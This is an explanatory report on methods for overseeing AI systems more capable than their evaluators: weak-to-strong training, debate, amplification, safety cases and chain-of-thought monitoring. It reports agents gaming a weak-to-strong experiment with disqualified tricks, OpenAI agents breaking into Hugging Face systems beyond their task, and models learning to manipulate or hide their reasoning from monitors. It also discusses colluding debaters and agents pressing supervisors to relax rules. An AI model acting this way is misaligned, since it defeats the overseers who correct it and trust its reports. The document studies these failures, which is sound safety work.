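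Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used small language models as stand-ins for human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, which gave the ceiling. Their measure was

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

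If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

One task was to find the first move in chess puzzles from Lichess. When the smallest models supplied the labels, students recovered almost none of the gap. When supervisor and student were close in size, students could recover more than 40%. With the supervisor held fixed, larger students recovered a smaller share, so a weak player's moves were least useful to the students with the most to gain.

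Burns and colleagues got better results by training in smaller steps. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled them for a larger one still, which labelled them for the final student. Accuracy then kept rising with the student's size instead of levelling off. This resembles nested oversight, except that each model trains the next instead of facing it in a contest.

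The results on other tasks varied widely. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap with the smallest supervisor. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. The results were least encouraging on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to an evaluator's job. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap there, and the intermediate models didn't help.

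These experiments used the GPT-4 family of 2023, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the difficulties that Burns and colleagues identified remain more relevant. Students copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the student was much more capable than its supervisor, accuracy on the preference task often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the supervisor's labels more closely. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires correct answers, which nobody has when the task is beyond human ability.

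Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when the supervisors are human. Language models learn a lot from their training text about what people think and say, but not about how a smaller model goes wrong. So a very capable model could easily predict which answer a person would approve.

### Later work on weak supervision

Theoretical work has since confirmed that the supervisor still matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's accuracy that come mainly from the weak supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor needs to generalise well, and its confidence should match how often it is right. The paper also advises against training the student too long on the weak labels.

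*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) concludes that the effect depends on what the student learned in pre-training. In its theoretical model, a student without pre-training can't get past the noise in the labels. Tests on hundreds of saved versions of language models support this. The finding bears on a worry Burns and colleagues already had. Their students had probably read human discussions of many of the tasks, so weak labels only had to bring out what they had learned from that text. No such text exists for superhuman skill, which may be harder to bring out.

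In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

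The agents had a great advantage over anyone supervising a superhuman system because they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers. They never saw the answers, but they could keep whatever scored well. Tasks the agents hadn't worked on are a fairer test of the methods. On those tasks, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in code. The other method the team tried recovered 75% in mathematics and made the results on code worse.

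The gains disappeared at full scale. The team applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system and got an improvement of half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as the agents' most effective method. But according to the technical report, this method had recovered 78% on the original task, so the team may not have tested the best method at full scale.

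The agents also gamed the experiment. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the student choose that answer without consulting the teacher. In the coding task, an agent ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the results. They caught them because they understood the tasks and could read what the agents had done, and oversight researchers can't count on always being able to do that.

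### What ties the final judgement to people

Several of the agents' methods worked by relying less on the teacher. The one tested on Sonnet 4 estimates where the teacher's labels are unreliable and relies more on the strong model's own answers there. This makes sense for a chess puzzle or a mathematical problem, because there is a correct answer and the stronger model is more likely to find it. It is riskier for questions about what people want. If the model disagrees with a person, its answer may reflect the person's intention better than the label does, or it may reflect a different standard, and the labels alone aren't enough to determine which.

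A new plan for a city's buses might save money by ending a night service that hospital cleaners depend on, though nobody thought about the cleaners when training began. In an oversight league, the evaluator has only the original examples of good plans, which may not include any with night buses. In a nested chain, a model several links away from any person gives the verdict, which depends on whether every link preserved concern for people like the cleaners. A model trained on weak labels may have learned to take such effects into account, or it may have learned to favor cheap plans because busy officials approve them.

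Under amplification, a critic or an opposing debater can point out the cleaners, and a person then decides how much they matter. The main advantage over the other three is that a consideration nobody foresaw can still change the verdict, and the person who weighs it is one of the people whose wishes are at stake. This advantage depends on the quality of the help. If the critic doesn't mention the cleaners, or a persuasive adviser explains them away, the amplified judge does no better than the rest.

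These approaches can also be combined with amplification. Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong generalisation as complementary to scalable oversight. An amplified person could supply better labels for a strong model, better examples for a league or a more reliable first link for a chain. Amplification also needs some weak-to-strong generalisation, because a reward model has to extend the amplified verdicts correctly to work that no person has seen.

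## The research programmes and what became of them

In 2022, Bricman named human amplification as his fallback and pointed to work at "parts of OpenAI, DeepMind, Conjecture, ARC, Ought". The five organisations have since diverged, and most now focus mainly on something other than helping a person judge.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described a plan to train models first on human feedback, then to help people evaluate, and finally to do alignment research. The second part was amplification, mainly through recursive reward modelling. OpenAI had already built a model that summarised a book's chapters, so that a rater who hadn't read the book could judge a summary of the whole. Another model wrote criticisms of its own summaries, which helped people find 50% more flaws in them.

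In the third part, OpenAI's researchers would gradually move from doing alignment research to reviewing what AI systems had done, because OpenAI believed that such research is much easier to evaluate than to produce. OpenAI warned that an AI assistant could spread its own biases through the evaluations, and that the weakest model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use.

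In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team for this plan, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. The team is best known for its weak-to-strong experiments from December 2023.

The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, and moved its staff of about 25 to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to the promised share. One said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. The team's short life is therefore poor evidence about whether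 its methods could have worked. CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for computer code, came out a few weeks after the team was disbanded, and Leike went to Anthropic to continue the same kind of research.

OpenAI also had a "mission alignment" team, which is easy to confuse with this one. It promoted the company's stated mission and had seven members when OpenAI broke it up in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

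The third part of the 2022 plan has advanced furthest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it now has an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and they decide on scaling up, pausing and releasing systems. They also had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

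By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If its people did nothing but review, they would have about two hours and 35 minutes for each day of agent work, so they could review everything only if review took less than a third as long as the work itself. The 2022 plan assumed that evaluation is easier than generation. Because the ratio of agent work to human work is rising, evaluation now has to be easier by a growing margin, or people have to leave more of the work unread.

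### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's safety researchers call their programme amplified oversight rather than scalable oversight, because "scalable" could also mean covering a large number of easy cases. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) called it one of their three "big bets" in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. They wanted to supervise each case almost as well as a person who understood every reason behind the system's output, which is a much higher standard than doing better than an unaided rater.

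Early debate experiments with language models as judges had disappointed Shah and colleagues. They thought the arguments were good and the judges were the problem. They planned to train model judges to imitate human judges better, then train the debaters against those judges. Two years later, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reported that most of the amplified oversight team's effort was going into debate experiments, but that this work was still unpublished. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether better judges fixed the problem.

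The programme is also a smaller part of the group's work than it was. It is now one of seven research areas and isn't among the highlights of the 2026 summary. Shah and Farquhar explain that the group used to avoid work on current products because these seemed a poor guide to future risks. The group now thinks today's models may resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, so it puts more effort into aligning Gemini, Google's main model.

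One of the team's methods limits what the agent can gain from fooling its evaluator, rather than improving the evaluator. In myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), the agent gets credit for each step only from the overseer's opinion of it, including how the overseer expects it to turn out, and not from later results. Suppose a club player trains a chess program this way. The program can't learn to play a harmless-looking move for the sake of a trick that earns a reward ten moves later. The club player doesn't have to spot the trick, because the later reward never reinforces the move that sets it up.

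Shah and Farquhar say the method remains competitive because the agent can still carry out long plans whose benefits the overseer can recognise and forecast. But an overseer who couldn't see the point of a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would give the agent no credit for it.

### Cyborgism and cognitive emulation at Conjecture

Conjecture, a London start-up, ran the incubator where Bricman wrote his essay. The company's researchers were interested in language models as simulators, which continue a text in whatever voice it suggests and have no steady goal of their own. In February 2023 Nicholas Kees Dupuis and janus, a pseudonymous researcher who had worked at Conjecture, based a proposal they called cyborgism on this view.

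In cyborgism, a person uses a language model as an extension of their own thinking. The person sets the goal and writes the beginning of an argument, and the model quickly produces several different continuations. The person chooses a promising one, edits it, and has the model continue from there. If a line of argument isn't working, they return to an earlier branch. A program called Loom displays the branches as a tree. Cyborgists preferred models without much training on human feedback, because that training makes the continuations more alike.

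The cyborg's model has no task to complete, and the person sees each step. This differs from giving a research task to an assistant that plans its own work. The assistant needs a goal, and its user mostly sees and checks the finished product.

The agent-evaluator game mostly disappears under this arrangement, because nobody trains the model on the user's choices. Some of the problem remains, because choosing the best of ten continuations is a form of best-of-n sampling with the person's judgement as the proxy. Someone who does this hundreds of times in a session will collect ideas that appeal to them, including wrong ones. It is hard to say how well cyborgism works, because its supporters have relied more on experience and examples than on controlled trials.

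The main AI companies built agents instead. In 2022 OpenAI shared the cyborgists' premise, writing that language models "out of the box" aren't independent agents and don't pursue their own goals in the world. Its researchers now use a different kind of system, running agents for days of work at a time.

Conjecture turned to cognitive emulation in 2023. It proposed to build systems that reason in steps a person could follow, with abilities that developers can predict and limit. Such a system should make roughly the same mistakes as a person, so that people could supervise it as they supervise each other. This narrows the capability gap by keeping the agent near human level rather than by amplifying the evaluator. In late 2024 Conjecture presented a roadmap for "cognitive software" based on similar ideas. It doesn't appear to have published a test comparing such a system with an ordinary language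 model, so the loss in performance is unknown.

Other proposals would raise human ability directly, through genetics or brain implants. In 2014 the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos by their genes might add about 11 IQ points. The main objection is the delay, because a child conceived today will not be an adult researcher until the late 2040s, about twenty years after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. Implants could arrive sooner, but existing ones mainly help paralysed people to control computers. They speed up communication between a person and a machine, which would do little to help an evaluator who can't follow a proof.

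### ARC and Ought

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, asked what to do when the evidence misleads even a well-assisted evaluator. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief swaps the diamond for a convincing photograph. The system's internal model may represent the theft, but the camera image looks normal, and a person would approve it no matter how much help they had in studying it.

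ARC wanted to train a "reporter" that answers questions using the system's knowledge. But two different reporters pass the same training, one that translates that knowledge honestly and one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. They disagree only where people are fooled, and the labels are wrong there too, so more human labels of the same quality can't separate them.

ARC ran a contest for solutions in early 2022, received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but the problem remained unsolved. ARC then moved towards mathematics, and its researchers look for "heuristic arguments", which explain why a network behaves as it does without proving it. They hope, among other things, to use these arguments to raise an alarm when a system produces a normal-looking result for an abnormal reason, as with the photograph. A person would then investigate the alarms instead of scoring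 every answer. ARC's group for testing dangerous capabilities became a separate organisation, METR, in 2023, and Christiano joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

Ought had split questions among people who each saw only a part. As language models improved, it gave the parts to models and let people inspect the intermediate steps. In early 2023 it reported that finding and repairing the weakest step raised accuracy on three kinds of question about scientific papers. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a medical trial, for example, rose from 25% to 65%. These results were better than those of its experiments with people, perhaps because the task of finding specific facts in a paper is easy to split into parts.

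Ought applied the idea in Elicit, a tool that searches the scientific literature and extracts findings into tables with supporting quotations. Elicit became an independent company in 2023. Its users are evaluators in a modest sense, since they can click through to the passage behind a claim. But the product helps people do research, whereas the original purpose was to train stronger systems on amplified judgements.

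### The debate safety case

The UK's AI Security Institute took up debate later. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, became its chief scientist, and the Institute has worked with Google DeepMind on the theory. In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues at the Institute sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

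Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with subtly wrong results. The company trains the agent through debate. The argument needs four claims to hold:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game means being mostly honest.
3. The agent doesn't become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

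Most of the mathematics about debate concerns the second claim. The first is hard to establish because two debaters might quietly agree not to expose each other's flaws. Buhl and colleagues answer that a debater who deliberately ignores a flaw gives up reward. If developers could show that the debater would gain almost no reward by trying more strategies, they would have evidence against such an agreement, but nobody yet knows how to show this for a large model.

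To support the third claim, the company would keep training the agent while it works. The fourth claim, probably the weakest, excludes uses where one mistake is disastrous. An agent that persuades its supervisors to relax the rules, or interferes with its own continued training, is no longer in the setting the argument assumed. Critics also doubt that two superhuman debaters would settle on honesty instead of competing to manipulate the judge. The reply is that a debater in these protocols can lose on a single inconsistency and can't hide it among other points, but this helps only if the judge recognises the inconsistency.

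The sketch is useful mainly because it shows how much a successful debate experiment would leave unproved. People keep an indirect role in it by supplying the judgements that a judge model learns to predict.

### Anthropic's two programmes

In a late 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman described the debate research he was leading at New York University and Anthropic. He wanted language models to answer factual questions that no person could otherwise answer, and he wanted a human judge to understand why the answer was right. The judge should stay at 50% confidence unless one side has made a fully satisfactory case, even if the other side argued badly. Bowman accepted that many debates would then end without a verdict, as long as the confident verdicts were correct.

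The human trials hadn't reached this standard. After months of practice, judges were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions. Bowman worried that people might have blind spots that no training removes. His plan also depended on judges learning from questions with known answers and then applying that skill to stranger ones. And it couldn't handle questions whose simplest correct argument is too complex for any person, a case that the original form of debate was designed for.

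A listener asked why the debaters shouldn't work like peer reviewers, who argue only for what they believe. Bowman replied that one can usually assume people believe what they argue for, but that he didn't want to assume this about a model. He compared debate to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. The later experiments by Elasky and colleagues moved towards peer review anyway, since their critic could agree with a solution it judged correct.

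By 2026 Anthropic was also testing automated alignment researchers, the copies of Claude that worked on weak-to-strong training. People chose the problem, built the scoring and disqualified the tricks they caught. Their role was close to the reviewing job that OpenAI had described in 2022, in a plan Leike helped write.

### AI models as the everyday evaluators

While these programmes studied how to help human judges, developers handed most of the routine judging to models, which apply rules written by people. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that an AI usually evaluates whether a model's actions in training fit a written specification or "constitution". Anthropic had introduced this kind of AI feedback in 2022. Human labels are expensive and slow to collect, and an agent that works for hours produces more than raters could read.

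Pachocki calls the approach very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered. His example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against tricking people but did other things plainly outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned. Rules can't list every case, and the AI evaluator used in training had not taught the agents to extend the rules as a person would have wanted.

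Debate research has followed the same path. Elasky and colleagues present debate as a way to produce training rewards, "not mainly as human assistance", and no person judged their debates. It is uncertain whether a model can replace the human judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges first gave their own answers to questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, then followed a debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker AI judges didn't improve. If this holds up, a developer who tests debate on people and then deploys it with a weaker model as judge may lose the benefit. The study also claims that the gain carries over to related topics, a kind of transfer that Bowman's plan needs. But the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, has a p-value of 1.0, so it is no evidence of transfer.

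Jain and colleagues tested a division of labour in which people rate only the cases where the AI rater is unsure, so they never see the mistakes it makes confidently.

Both large companies now also rely on reading the agent's reasoning. Current models write out a chain of thought before they act, and another model can scan it for signs of bad intent. This gives the evaluator an advantage that doesn't depend on skill, as if a weak chess player could read the opponent's notes. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that training gives the model no reason to disguise it. Shah and Farquhar add that on hard tasks a model needs the written reasoning to succeed, so the reasoning has to contain the relevant information.

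The advantage may not last. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at working without writing it down. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Google DeepMind is preparing to fall back on AI control if the reasoning becomes unreadable.

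### Whether the methods would fail together

Since no single method is dependable enough, developers often speak of defence in depth, in which several imperfect protections back each other up. Dung and Mai point out that this works only if the protections fail at different times. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten fail at once in one case in ten billion. If they always fail together, all ten fail in 10% of cases.

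Real methods will lie somewhere in between. Suppose two methods each fail 10% of the time, with half of those failures coming from one shared cause that defeats both and the rest independent. They fail together about 5.3% of the time, compared with 1% if they were fully independent, so adding the second method removes less than half of the risk.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail. The table shows their verdicts on the five methods closest to human judgement. "Fails" means the condition gives the method a real chance of failing.

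| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept extra cost | Holds | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Fails |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Inconsistent |
| AI systems collude | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Inconsistent |
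| Narrow bad training spreads to other behaviour | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Judging isn't much easier than doing | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Every condition that clearly defeats debate also defeats AI feedback and weak-to-strong training. On this analysis, debate protects a developer who already uses those two methods against only one more condition, early faking. Human amplification through debate is therefore a weaker backup for current methods than it might appear.

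Iterated amplification looks much more independent, but some of its favourable ratings are doubtful. In their table, Dung and Mai rate it as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they say that the models working on different subquestions may be prone to both. They also consider the difficulty of judging irrelevant to it, but the person in the loop has to decide whether the helpers' answers are good enough to combine, which means judging work they didn't do. The method's clearest disadvantage is cost, and Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained with it.

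The verdicts are the two researchers' estimates, which they call exploratory, and we can't tell from a shared weakness how often two methods would fail at once. Their most practical suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering, which finds patterns inside a network that correspond to ideas such as honesty and adjusts them. By their estimates, the two methods together cover every condition in the table except the last. However, it isn't yet known whether debate can be added to companies' current training methods.
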